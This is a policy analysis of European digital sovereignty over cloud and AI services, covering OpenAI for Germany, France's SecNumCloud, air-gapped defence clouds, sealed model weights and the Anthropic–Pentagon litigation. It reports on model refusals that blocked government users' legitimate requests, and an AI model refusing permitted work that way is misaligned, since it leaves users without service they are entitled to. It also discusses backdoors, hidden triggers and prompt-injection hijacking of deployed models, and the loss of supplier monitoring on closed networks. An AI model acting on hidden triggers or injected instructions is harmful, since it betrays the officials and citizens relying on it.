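Escrow would suit an AI model better than it suits a cloud platform, because a trustee with a usable copy of the weights doesn't have to rebuild them from source. The main question about OpenAI for Germany is therefore where the weights are stored.

SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany on 24 September 2025. OpenAI (2025) said the service would let millions of public employees use its technology on Delos Cloud, with a launch planned for 2026. The first uses would include managing records and analysing administrative data, partly through AI agents built into existing work. SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud to 4,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, and to invest further if demand justified it.

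With less than a month of 2026 left, no launch appears to have been announced. The federal government does want AI in its own cloud. In May 2026 the digital ministry awarded a contract worth up to €250 million for an AI cloud (Cornelißen, 2026, *KI-Cloud und GovTech*). The OpenAI service depends on Delos, so a delay in the federal review would hold up both Delos and the OpenAI service.

The announcement says the service will run on Delos and meet strict data rules, but it does not name any models or say whether OpenAI's weights will sit on Delos's machines. At least some models will probably run in Germany, because there would be little reason to buy 4,000 GPUs just to pass questions on to someone else's data centre. If each running copy of a large model took eight GPUs, Delos could hold 500 copies. The models could still be hosted in several ways, and how much control Germany would have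 depends on which is used.

If Delos is only a gateway and the models run in data centres that OpenAI or Microsoft controls, a caseworker's question and the attached claimant's file would leave Delos in a form the model can read. Delos could filter what goes out and close the connection, but a cut-off would end the service within minutes.

If Delos stores the encrypted weights and OpenAI keeps the key that starts the model, the claimant's file can stay in Germany. After a cut-off, Delos might keep the copies already running, but it could lose them one by one as machines restarted. German inspectors could not scan the encrypted weights for hidden triggers.

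A readable copy of the model with a lasting licence would change the verdict most. Delos could run the model for as long as its processors lasted. The model would fall behind newer ones, and the software around it would still need patches, but if it sorted benefit claims adequately, it would still sort similar claims months later. The German authorities could also test it as thoroughly as current methods allow. But OpenAI is unlikely to hand over a readable copy of a closed model.

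OpenAI could use its open-weight models instead. It published two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and the larger can run on a single high-end GPU. Germany could download them without OpenAI for Germany. They are far behind the best closed models of late 2026, so an administration that chose them would have a less capable model, but nobody could take its copy away.

### The six questions

| | Microsoft Cloud Germany | Delos Cloud | OpenAI for Germany |
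|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | T-Systems controlled access to customer data | Delos controls access; who holds the software signing keys is undisclosed | Delos for stored data; any key that starts the model is undisclosed |
| Who holds the weights or code? | T-Systems had running software, with no published right to the source | Delos has running software; source for updates promised, emergency rights in a memorandum | Undisclosed |
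| Who ships the updates? | Microsoft | Microsoft, through a connection under federal review | Presumably OpenAI; who may refuse a new model is undisclosed |
| Whom can Washington compel? | Microsoft directly | Microsoft directly, SAP through its American business | OpenAI and Microsoft directly, SAP through its American business |
| Who could stop it? | T-Systems could bar access; Microsoft closed the service | Delos's and Arvato's staff | Delos's staff |
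| How long would it last alone? | No published test | No published test | Minutes as a gateway, perhaps years with a usable copy |

German trustees can still face American pressure through their parent companies. Deutsche Telekom, the parent of T-Systems, controls T-Mobile US, one of the largest American phone companies. SAP's shares trade in New York, and many of its customers are American. These ties don't by themselves let an American court give orders to a German subsidiary, and German law might forbid the subsidiary to obey. But a parent with billions of dollars at stake in the United States could suffer losses there if its trustee defied the US government. A public body or a purely domestic company would have less to lose, but it might lack the money to build a cloud.

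None of the three has a published rule that would let a German minister order the system stopped because it was behaving badly. A customer can stop using Delos at any time, and the staff can turn off machines. That is probably enough for email. If several hundred offices shared one faulty model, each would have to notice the fault and decide for itself whether to stop using the model, unless the contract or the law authorized someone to decide for all of them.

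The last row would be the easiest to improve. SAP has assessed its own non-Microsoft cloud as meeting the BSI's C3A criteria, which include the yearly disconnection test. Delos could disconnect from Microsoft for a month while its pilot customers keep working, then publish what broke and when.

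## France's SecNumCloud, S3NS and Bleu

France has a published test for cloud trustees. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to services that pass about 1,200 checks, some technical and others on the provider's nationality, ownership and management. S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, has passed with a cloud built on Google's technology. Bleu, which the telephone company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini created to run Microsoft's cloud, had not passed by mid-May 2026.

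S3NS and Bleu are both local operators, like Delos in Germany. Google says S3NS could run without it for up to twelve months.

### What version 3.2 requires

ANSSI's first binding rules date from December 2016. Its current rules, version 3.2 of *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), mainly added protection against non-EU law.

A provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU country. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24 per cent of the capital or votes, and all such shareholders together at most 39 per cent. They may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board. For example, a French provider complies with the ownership limits if an American supplier owns 20 per cent and a Gulf fund owns 15 per cent. If a Japanese bank then buys 5 per cent, non-EU ownership reaches 40 per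 cent and the provider no longer complies.

Ownership caps alone would not achieve much. ByteDance's 19.9 per cent stake in the American TikTok venture would fall within the French limit for a single shareholder, yet ByteDance still supplies the algorithm. ANSSI therefore also restricts what suppliers can access. A subcontractor from outside the EU, or controlled by a non-EU company, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. The ban also covers system logs, administrators' identities and access settings, because these would help an intruder plan a break-in.

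Under SecNumCloud, the provider must store and process the data in the EU and administer the service from there. Support staff may work from elsewhere, but the provider must list what they can do and supervise their access from inside the EU. Its contract must disclose whether anyone may administer or support the system remotely. Other chapters of SecNumCloud cover staff selection, remote diagnosis and maintenance, and monitoring of outbound traffic.

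One SecNumCloud clause covers a supplier's departure. It requires any outside company that helps deliver the service either to hold the qualification itself or to guarantee the provider "autonomie d'exploitation" (operating autonomy). ANSSI defines this as the ability to keep the service running with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. Hardly any other company could maintain Google's private code, so in practice S3NS must rely on its own staff. The clause does not set how many months this autonomy must last.

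Customers have some protection if a provider stops complying. The provider must tell them within a month of any change that could affect its compliance with the clauses on foreign law, and they may leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification. They also have a right to take their data in a documented format. But a qualified provider can also sell unqualified services, so a ministry that chooses a provider from ANSSI's list without specifying the qualified service in its contract may get none of these protections.

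### Which of the four powers the rules give

SecNumCloud mainly gives France the power to constrain. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, explained the reasoning under oath at an Assemblée nationale hearing on 30 April 2026 (*Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). Encryption does not stop a provider from reading data that it has to process, and Strubel considers confidential computing neither reliable enough nor widely usable enough to change that, a harsher judgement than Chavez's. SecNumCloud therefore requires the operator to be European and to protect the data from everyone else, but does not try to protect the data from the operator itself.

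The rules let a French operator prevent a sudden shutdown, but they do not stop the system from declining once updates end. Strubel said that a technology supplier with no access to the data and no part in daily operation cannot interrupt the service, so the "kill switch" scenario does not apply. But he also said that a long interruption of updates would be a major problem for any cloud, because security declines quickly. In his view, nobody has an answer to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology, and Europe's position would soon become untenable without updates.

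Strubel's agency awards SecNumCloud, so he has a reason to defend it. His admission about updates goes against that interest, so it deserves more weight than his assurance about the switch.

Customers must agree to let ANSSI audit the service. Strubel told the defence committee on 13 May that the agency can carry out only about 50 audits a year with its own staff (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). The state and France's roughly 300 operators of vital infrastructure run thousands of systems between them. Private auditors approved by ANSSI do further checks. The clauses on foreign law do not give the state a right to read the supplier's source code, though S3NS has obtained access to Google's.

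An operator with its own staff in the building can always shut the machines down, but the state has less control. ANSSI can suspend or withdraw the qualification after a complaint, which would let customers leave but would not shut anything down. If a benefits model began rejecting valid claims, the ministry would still need someone with the authority to order it stopped.

France reached the opposite conclusion about 5G networks. Strubel explained that a 5G supplier must work directly on the network, so the only safe course is to exclude some suppliers. His comparison suggests that an AI model run from files on the operator's machines resembles the cloud case, since the supplier can stay out of daily operation. A model that the supplier hosts and changes as it likes is much closer to the 5G case, whichever company acts as the intermediary.

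Strubel also objects to schemes that grade sovereignty on a scale. He argues that a provider is either exposed to foreign law or it isn't, and that a good overall mark can hide complete exposure. This objection is sound against averages but weaker against the Commission's SEAL levels, which count only a bidder's lowest mark.

### Thales with Google, Orange and Capgemini with Microsoft

Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, head of public affairs for Google's cloud business, testified under oath on 13 May 2026 that Thales is "seul maître à bord" (the sole master on board) at S3NS (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto, and the qualification rules would cap any Google shareholding at 24 per cent. The French state is Thales's largest shareholder.

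S3NS's Premi3ns service received SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025 after about five years of work. The qualification lasts three years and covers about 30 services, including rented machines, software platforms and containers, which are packages of software that run the same way on different machines. It does not cover finished applications such as office suites. At the same hearing, Amazon's representative said its ordinary cloud offers more than 200 services. The companies may count differently, but a ministry moving to S3NS should expect fewer services.

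Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, described Bleu as a French company entirely independent of Microsoft, which holds no shares in it and has no operational control over it. Bleu's services have no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. Microsoft's technology director, Philippe Limantour, told the inquiry's chairman that Bleu was already there and lacked only SecNumCloud qualification. Bleu has the mutual-assistance agreement with Delos.

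| | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | Thales | Orange and Capgemini |
| Technology | Google | Microsoft |
| Supplier's place in the company | Observer's seat, no vote or veto | No shares |
| SecNumCloud | Qualified in December 2025 for three years | Not yet qualified on 13 May 2026 |
| Running without the supplier | Up to 12 months, according to Google | Continuity plans, according to Microsoft |

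These accounts come from the two suppliers, which profit when customers believe in the separation. But the suppliers gave them under oath, and a false statement about a board seat would be easy to expose. "Entirely independent" is a less precise claim, plausible for ownership and daily management, but everything Bleu sells depends on Microsoft's software.

### How an update gets in

Google's updates reach S3NS every day, because a cloud provider has to fix both its own platform and the large catalogue of operating systems and databases that customers can start on demand. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that French teams have access to the source code and can inspect, test and verify each update. Updates stay in quarantine during these checks before they reach the running system, which S3NS's own staff operate.

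Strubel found it ironic that Google's updates are checked much more closely at S3NS than Microsoft's are on ordinary government computers, where they install almost automatically. A state that worries about its cloud but accepts every update to its desktops is still exposed through the desktops.

Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green member and the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether the French side aimed to rebuild the software from its source code. Strubel described reading and testing the code but did not mention compiling it, so it is unclear, as with Delos, whether anyone in France can show that the running programs match the source code. He accepted that reading code does not reveal every flaw.

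The need to install security repairs quickly makes them harder to check. By Strubel's figures, around 30 per cent of published software flaws come under attack within 24 hours. Suppose Google repairs a serious flaw and the details become public the same day. If S3NS spends three days examining the repair, attackers have that long to use the flaw against French ministries, but installing it within the hour leaves no time to examine it properly. The sensible compromise is to install urgent repairs quickly and examine everything else more slowly, but anyone who wanted to get a hidden change past the French teams would then label it urgent.

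Chatelain raised the related worry that qualifying a new offering takes six months, while updates arrive daily. Qualification and updating are separate processes. ANSSI examines the provider and its procedures, and the provider applies those procedures to each update. The value of the qualification therefore depends on how well the provider's staff do this work each day.

### Preparing the French operators

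*Sovereignty as an SRE problem* (Beckett, 2026) describes what it took to get S3NS's staff ready. Dave Beckett, an engineer who worked on the project at Google from 2023 to 2026, treats sovereignty as a question of site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running. S3NS's staff would run a system that Google had built for its own engineers, who, when something broke, could ask the people who wrote the code.

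Beckett divides the difficulty into three problems. The first is meeting the availability commitment that providers normally make, because S3NS has only one region, made up of three zones (separate groups of machines). It should be able to survive the loss of one zone, but it has no second region to take over if the whole region fails, and it does not offer features that need several regions.

Staffing is the next problem. The software is too large for one person to know, and the work of running it is sized for an organisation whose developers sit nearby. If each specialist could look after three of the roughly 30 qualified services, ten would have to be on duty at all times. With 35-hour weeks, that takes 48 people before holidays and illness, and S3NS would have to find them in a country where few engineers have seen how Google's cloud works internally.

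Complexity is another problem, because a smaller team still has to run a system of the same size. Beckett points out that the three problems make each other worse, because a complex system takes expertise that a company cannot hire quickly, and without enough experts the company cannot keep its promised availability. An availability of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month, so if an engineer needs an hour to find the right tool during a night-time outage, the company has already broken its promise.

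Google's instructions for handling faults were written for people who already knew the service, so Beckett's team looked for steps that would confuse a newcomer and had them rewritten. There was no complete list of the tools an on-call engineer would need, and identifying them took months. Training had to be run across up to nine time zones. The team also set up a rota in which Google's engineers received the same alerts and instructions that the French operators would later receive, to test whether these were enough to act on.

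The rota was a good rehearsal, except that Google's engineers could turn to the developers when the instructions failed. S3NS can still do so to a limited extent, under supervision, but could not in a cut-off. Beckett writes that "deep changes still come from the people who wrote the code" and that some measures Google considers routine have to go back to Google. S3NS would lose both from the first day of a cut-off.

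Beckett's account is the most useful evidence on the skills question because he describes the gaps he was paid to close and admits which ones remained. However, he was not the system's architect or a member of S3NS's staff, and he left before the end of its first year of qualified operation.

### Twelve months alone

Google says the system can run for up to twelve months if the connection to Google breaks, according to Beckett, which is four times the 90 days that Germany's C3A criteria reportedly envisage. The twelve months is a design figure from the supplier. Customers have not yet seen the system run alone for that long, because S3NS has held its qualification for only a year and has taken daily updates during that time.

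If the US government ordered Google to stop supplying S3NS, the benefits ministry's programs would keep running. S3NS's staff would still hold the administrators' accounts, and the data would still be in France. The ministry might not notice any change, but S3NS would stop receiving updates and could no longer ask Google about difficult faults.

Security would suffer first. Researchers and companies now publish about 50,000 software flaws a year, according to Strubel. Most are in software that S3NS does not use, and it could still download fixes for open-source components such as Linux. If only one flaw in 500 affected code that Google alone can fix, S3NS would have about eight unfixed flaws after a month and 100 after a year. Attackers would be using about 30 of those 100 within a day of publication.

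S3NS could reduce the risk from most of these flaws without a patch by switching off the affected feature, blocking certain traffic or moving a vulnerable service behind another barrier. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that nobody can correct every flaw at once and that systems should be able to tolerate some for a time. But each of these workarounds removes something customers use or adds work for the operators. By the third month, S3NS would probably be running fewer services, with more rules for using them.

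Spare parts would become a concern later, when stocks ran low. If S3NS had 20,000 disks and 4 per cent failed each year, it would need about 67 replacements a month. A warehouse can hold a year's supply, and many companies sell ordinary disks. The graphics chips that run AI models are harder to replace because American companies design most of them and American export controls cover the advanced ones. An operator expecting a long cut-off would keep its best chips for the most important work.

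Expertise would decline last and be the hardest to restore. Engineers who had trained with Google would leave, and their successors would learn from colleagues and from documents that Google no longer corrected. Beckett notes that better preparation does not reduce the rate of unusual events. By the second half of the year, S3NS would be handling these events on a system full of its own temporary repairs, which Google's instructions did not cover.

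French engineers could also learn to change the software during a crisis, since they have the source code and would have a strong reason to try. Strubel sees their growing command of American technology as a welcome side effect of the arrangement. S3NS could write its own patches only if enough of its staff can develop the software, which is a rarer skill than operating it.

De Lescazes drew a parallel with France's choice in the 1950s to buy reactor licences from the American company Westinghouse. He said that French nuclear plants, apart from the newest type, still run on those licences. The parallel is only partly encouraging, because French industry had decades to learn how to build, repair and redesign the reactors, and a reactor design does not need daily changes.

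The twelve months are best understood as time to move to another provider. De Lescazes said SecNumCloud has required an exit plan since 2016, but he also told the Assemblée nationale that after a cut-off "nothing would be simple" and any migration would be very complex. By comparison, Britain gave its telephone companies seven and a half years to remove Huawei from 5G. A ministry with one year would have to choose a new provider within weeks, at the same time as every other S3NS customer. If the cut-off covered American technology in general, the other qualified clouds would lose updates too, because, according to Strubel, they all contain foreign components.

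### AI on a qualified cloud

ANSSI published version 3.2 of SecNumCloud eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and its rules suit stored files much better than AI models. In March 2026 S3NS offered graphics chips for rent. It planned to add open-weight models late in the year and Gemini, Google's closed family of models, after that.

Renting chips leaves the state with more control than using Gemini would. The benefits ministry can already download an open-weight model and run it itself on rented chips. After a cut-off it would keep the weights, and engineers could retrain the model if it developed a fault. Gemini would raise the same questions as OpenAI for Germany about who holds the weights and the key that starts the model. Even if S3NS held a usable copy, probably only Google could repair it.

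Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026. If qualifying a service took a month, a team that treated each model as a new service and qualified them one at a time would need four months. Chatelain cited six months for a new offering, and at that pace a model released in November would reach the ministry in May. S3NS might instead treat a new model as an update to an already qualified service. That would be quicker, but it would leave the decision on the model to the daily checks.

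A delay of some months does little harm to a ministry that sorts benefit claims, and gives it time to test the new version on its own forms. The delay is more serious if the new version corrects a weakness, such as one that lets claimants hijack the model with hidden instructions. As Strubel pointed out, engineers cannot correct a model with a simple patch. They have to retrain it, and the result is less certain.

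The checks are also much less useful for AI, since reading source code reveals little about a model's weights. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that no current method gives AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software. When a model behaves strangely, investigators often cannot tell whether someone attacked it or it malfunctioned on its own. ANSSI is working on the problem with the research institute Inria, as part of a national institute for AI evaluation.

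France's access to foreign models was also limited. As of 30 April, ANSSI had not been able to test Mythos, an Anthropic model that had attracted attention for finding software flaws, and Strubel was judging it from second-hand accounts. A French operator can give the state access only to the models that suppliers choose to provide.

If slow approval means that only one or two models reach a qualified cloud each year, most ministries will use those, and an attack that works on the benefits office will probably work on the tax office too. Strubel warned the defence committee that rolling out the same models everywhere could create weaknesses across the whole digital system.

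### What the National Assembly's inquiry concluded

The inquiry into France's digital dependence adopted its report on 8 July 2026, after 45 hearings with 112 people. The report contains 18 recommendations and 29 proposals, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. Chatelain called SecNumCloud effective at containing the risks of cloud use in the central administration when she presented the report, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026). She assessed the qualification as a whole and did not single out S3NS or Bleu.

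Her main complaint was that too few organisations use qualified clouds. The social, justice and culture ministries still had systems on clouds that did not meet government policy. Operators of vital infrastructure relied largely on non-European clouds, even though Strubel had testified that any critical system they put in a cloud must be on a SecNumCloud service. SecNumCloud's rules are the strictest in Europe, but they do not protect data that a hospital or power company stores elsewhere. The government had tightened the rules for its own data before the inquiry reported. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026) records Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, saying in May that the government had published a long-awaited decree on protecting sensitive state data.

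The inquiry took cut-offs more seriously than the suppliers did. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026) describes a general cut-off as a critical scenario for which France should prepare, and treats the interruption of updates as a separate vulnerability. De Bilbao had told the members in May that the probability of a cut-off was extremely low or even non-existent, since it would be suicidal for a company with Microsoft's investments in Europe. This is a good reason to think Microsoft doesn't want a cut-off, but a poor guide to what it would do under an order from Washington. A month after his testimony, such an order led Anthropic to suspend two models. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, cited that case in July as proof that the threat was real.

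De Lescazes had defended the French partnership on other grounds, arguing that France would run a greater risk by doing without the world's best technology than by using it, and that S3NS benefits from research costing Google billions. This argument is strongest in normal times, when S3NS's customers probably get a more capable and better-protected service than a new French company could build alone. They gradually lose that advantage once the updates stop.

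Chatelain proposed that by 2030 every public contract for outside software should include escrow. Google has similarly promised direct customers of its ordinary cloud access to its code if its service is interrupted, so that those with the necessary engineers can continue. An American order could forbid the handover in either case, as it could with Microsoft's Swiss repository.

They also assume that the customer could use the code. Vincent Thiébaut, an inquiry member who has worked with open-source software, warned that even its users depend on a contractor or an in-house team for every change. Chatelain reported that the ministries most dependent on foreign clouds have the fewest digital specialists. Some had outsourced as much as 90 per cent of their digital work, including project management. Such a ministry could receive a complete copy of Google's code and have no staff able to build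 it.

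## Disconnected clouds for armed forces

S3NS takes updates from Google every day. Armed forces with secret data usually want more separation, so they run the supplier's software in their own buildings on a disconnected, or air-gapped, cloud. Google sells one called Google Distributed Cloud, and several armed forces have bought it.

### Who has bought one and who runs it

The British Ministry of Defence awarded Google a £400 million contract in September 2025. Google Cloud (2025) said the platform would keep the ministry's data on British territory and under its direct control, and that Google's AI tools would follow. In November NATO's communications agency signed a smaller, "multi-million" dollar contract with Google for a training centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) signed a standing offer with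 Google in December that includes "ongoing upgrades".

Germany's buyer is BWI, a federally owned company that provides IT to the armed forces, the Bundeswehr. BWI will get two cloud instances by the end of 2027, according to heise online's *Bundeswehr relies on Google Cloud*. Techzine's *Google to provide air-gapped Distributed Cloud to German Bundeswehr* adds that the instances are physically separate and will be housed in the Bundeswehr's own data centres.

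Who employs the staff matters as much as where the cloud is housed. If BWI's employees run the German cloud, the local operator belongs to the state and has no American parent or shareholders. In Britain, Google will hire a dedicated team to manage the technology, according to *MOD awards Google Cloud £400 million cloud contract* (Horton, 2025). Even if every member of that team is a British citizen with a security clearance, their employer is still subject to American orders. Deutsche Telekom offers staff from a third party, its subsidiary T-Systems, which was the trustee in Microsoft's first German cloud. T-Systems manages a version of Google's product on the customer's premises or in its own data centre, starting with four racks of machines.

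The air-gapped version of Google's cloud includes machine translation and Gemini, though not necessarily every AI feature, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A disconnected cloud cannot send questions to a data centre elsewhere, so Gemini's weights must be on the customer's machines, though the customer may not be able to read them. OpenAI has not publicly committed to putting its models' weights on customers' machines in Germany.

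### Updates, licences and spare parts

To update a closed network, the supplier typically prepares and signs a package. The customer's staff download it on a connected machine, check the signature, scan the files for malware and carry them across on a disk. Some networks use a data diode instead of a disk, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. The staff try the update on a test system before installing it. With two separate environments, the Bundeswehr could try each update in one before installing it in the other.

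This gives the customer firm control over what goes in and when, but security fixes arrive late. If packages come monthly and testing takes two weeks, a flaw disclosed just after one package closes may stay unpatched for six weeks. Carrying files in also gives an attacker a way into the isolated network. The Stuxnet malware is thought to have reached Iran's isolated uranium-enrichment plant on a USB stick.

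An expiring licence can end a service without any signal from abroad. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* include conditions for software on the customer's own systems. When such a licence expires, the customer may lose only the legal right to use the program. But some suppliers of offline software also issue a signed file with an end date, which the program checks against the local clock. The program stops on that date unless the supplier sends a new file, so a government could cut off the customer by forbidding the renewal. Setting the clock back would disrupt the logs and the digital certificates that the machines use to identify one another. Those certificates also expire, so the customer must be able to issue new ones.

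Machines wear out, and a closed network makes even warranty repairs awkward, because a disk that has held secrets normally cannot go back to the manufacturer. The model also becomes outdated. An intelligence analyst who asks about a drone that entered service after the model's training will get a poor answer unless she supplies the documents herself. If somebody discovers that a certain hidden instruction in a captured document can hijack the model, that instruction will keep working until the customer installs a new model.

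### How long a cut-off would take to hurt

If the US government forbade Google to supply a European defence ministry, the ministry's disconnected cloud, including Gemini, would run as before on the first day, provided that the ministry's own staff operated it. If Google's employees operated it, the ministry would have to find replacements who knew the system or hire the team away from Google that week. The ministry should also check when its licence expires.

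A year without patches would be less dangerous for a disconnected cloud than for S3NS, because an attacker would first have to get inside the closed network. Armed forces attract attackers who can do that, by bribing a technician or tampering with a delivery. Once inside, they could exploit a year's worth of publicly known, unpatched flaws. Any annual licence would also have expired by the end of that year, and the operators would be dealing with unfamiliar faults without Google's help.

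After three years the hardware would be the main problem. If the cloud started with 800 AI chips and lost 6 per cent of them a year, about 665 would remain. The ministry might obtain newer chips, but its three-year-old software would probably lack the drivers to run them. Many of the people Google had trained would have moved to other jobs, since military staff often change posts every two or three years. Gemini would still translate intercepted messages about as well as before, but the ministry's opponents would be using models three years newer. By then the ministry would do better to install a recent open-weight model, if it still had engineers who could make one run on the old platform.

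These estimates are rough, and a badly chosen licence could leave the owner with much less time. A disconnected cloud still gives its owner more time than the connected arrangements in Germany and France.

### Weights the customer cannot read

A closed model on a customer's premises is easy to steal. If the model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, it fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and an administrator could copy it in an afternoon. Google could never recall the copy, and whoever had it could remove its refusals or sell it to a competitor.

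Suppliers therefore want to seal the weights with confidential computing, so that they are readable only inside the chip's protected area. On a closed network the supplier can't check the chip remotely before it releases the key, so it has to leave something behind to do the checking, such as a tamper-resistant device in the customer's rack. The sequence would then be:

1. The chip loads the supplier's approved program and produces a signed record of it.
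2. The device compares the record with a list of approved versions.
3. If they match, the device sends the key into the protected area, where the chip decrypts the weights.
4. The customer sends in questions and receives answers, but never sees the weights.

The customer can still unplug the machines and decide who may use the model and for what. But it can't scan the weights for hidden triggers, study the activity between the model's layers or retrain the model, unless the supplier has built tools for this inside the protected area. If the model keeps mistaking one type of friendly vehicle for an enemy vehicle, the army can add a warning to the model's instructions or stop using it for that task. To get a corrected model, it has to ask the supplier, which could not help after a cut-off.

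| Power | With sealed weights | With a readable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Test questions and answers only | Also scan the weights and study the inner layers |
| Constrain | Limit users, data and tools, and refuse updates | The same, plus retraining |
| Shut down | Yes | Yes, on every machine the customer controls |
| Keep running | While the chips, the licence and the key device last | While suitable chips last |

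The key device is another weak point. If it breaks or reaches a built-in end date, all the customer's encrypted copies of the model become useless. A ministry that buys a sealed model therefore needs spare key devices as much as spare chips.

Both sides have reasonable concerns. A supplier that hands over readable weights is trusting a foreign government and everyone who works for it with its most valuable property. A ministry that accepts sealed weights is putting a foreign model it cannot examine among its secrets. One compromise would let the host state's inspectors run their own scans inside the protected area and take away only the results, much as Oracle was to read TikTok's code without copying it. Sealing also protects weights less well from a state than from a dishonest administrator, because researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from the protected areas of several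 kinds of processor. A supplier that worries about this may keep its best models out of such clouds.

### Whether a supplier can disable a deployed model

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, produced court evidence on whether a supplier can access a model inside a customer's closed network. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

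Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the technical case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited a case where an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic replied in an April filing that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company had no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

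The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out evidence that once Anthropic gives the model to the department or one of its main contractors, it has no access to the model and cannot see what users ask. According to the same evidence, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it because it cannot patch it like ordinary software. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it.

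Much of this came from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, who was not neutral. But the government, which controlled the networks and had strong reason to contradict the declaration, offered no evidence against it. The department was auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions and did not claim to have found any. At a July hearing, Judge Rita Lin said she had seen no evidence that the company could "flip some kind of kill switch", according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Her ruling of 27 August found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access and set aside the designation under the narrower law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

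The other court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, considered future versions of Claude as well as the installed one. In April it had told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation under the broader law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered the kill switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber".

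*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one case of refusals in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. A refusal trained into the weights would go with the model onto a closed network, where the customer would have to wait for a new version to fix it.

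The judges disagreed mainly about the law. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive subversion. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn open contract terms into a security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

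The two rulings are consistent on the technical point. The supplier could not reach the model already running, but it could shape the next version or decline to deliver it. A customer that tests each new version and may keep the old one has a fair defence against unwanted changes, although tests reveal little about hidden behaviour. If the supplier withholds the new version, keeping the old one only gives the customer time. The evidence concerned Claude on American networks, so a ministry in another country buying Gemini would need similar evidence about Google's cloud software, the licence and any device that holds the key.

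The Pentagon also needed time to stop using Claude, even though it had called Anthropic a threat to national security. It gave its offices 180 days to remove the model, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months.

### Control without outside monitoring

Disconnection ensures that the host state can shut a system down and largely constrain it, because the state's own staff control the machines and everything that enters them. It also lets the system run without the supplier for a limited time. But it does little to help the state inspect the system while the weights stay sealed, and it removes the supplier's help in fixing any problems inspectors find.

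Disconnection also prevents the supplier from noticing misuse. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. According to Lin's order, the version for national-security users only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its contractual ban on mass surveillance. If an officer used a model on a closed network to track a former partner, or a unit used it against peaceful protesters, the supplier would not know. The supplier also could not identify an intruder on the network by recognising methods used in attacks on its other customers.

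Some governments will regard this as an advantage. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and there is a good argument that a private foreign company should not supervise an elected government's army. Someone still should, so a host state that removes the supplier's monitoring could require logs that the unit using the model cannot erase, and give an inspector outside the chain of command clearance to read them.

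## US disclosure law and the local operator

When a ministry runs a disconnected cloud in its own building, the supplier has almost nothing to give an American prosecutor. But most public bodies use connected services, where it matters whether a local operator really puts their data beyond the supplier's reach. The two American laws of most concern are the CLOUD Act of 2018, which is used in criminal investigations, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which is used by intelligence agencies. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection under it continues.

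### From the Irish emails to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American search warrant has no force in Ireland. The US government replied that nobody needed to search anything in Ireland, because a Microsoft employee could retrieve the emails from the United States.

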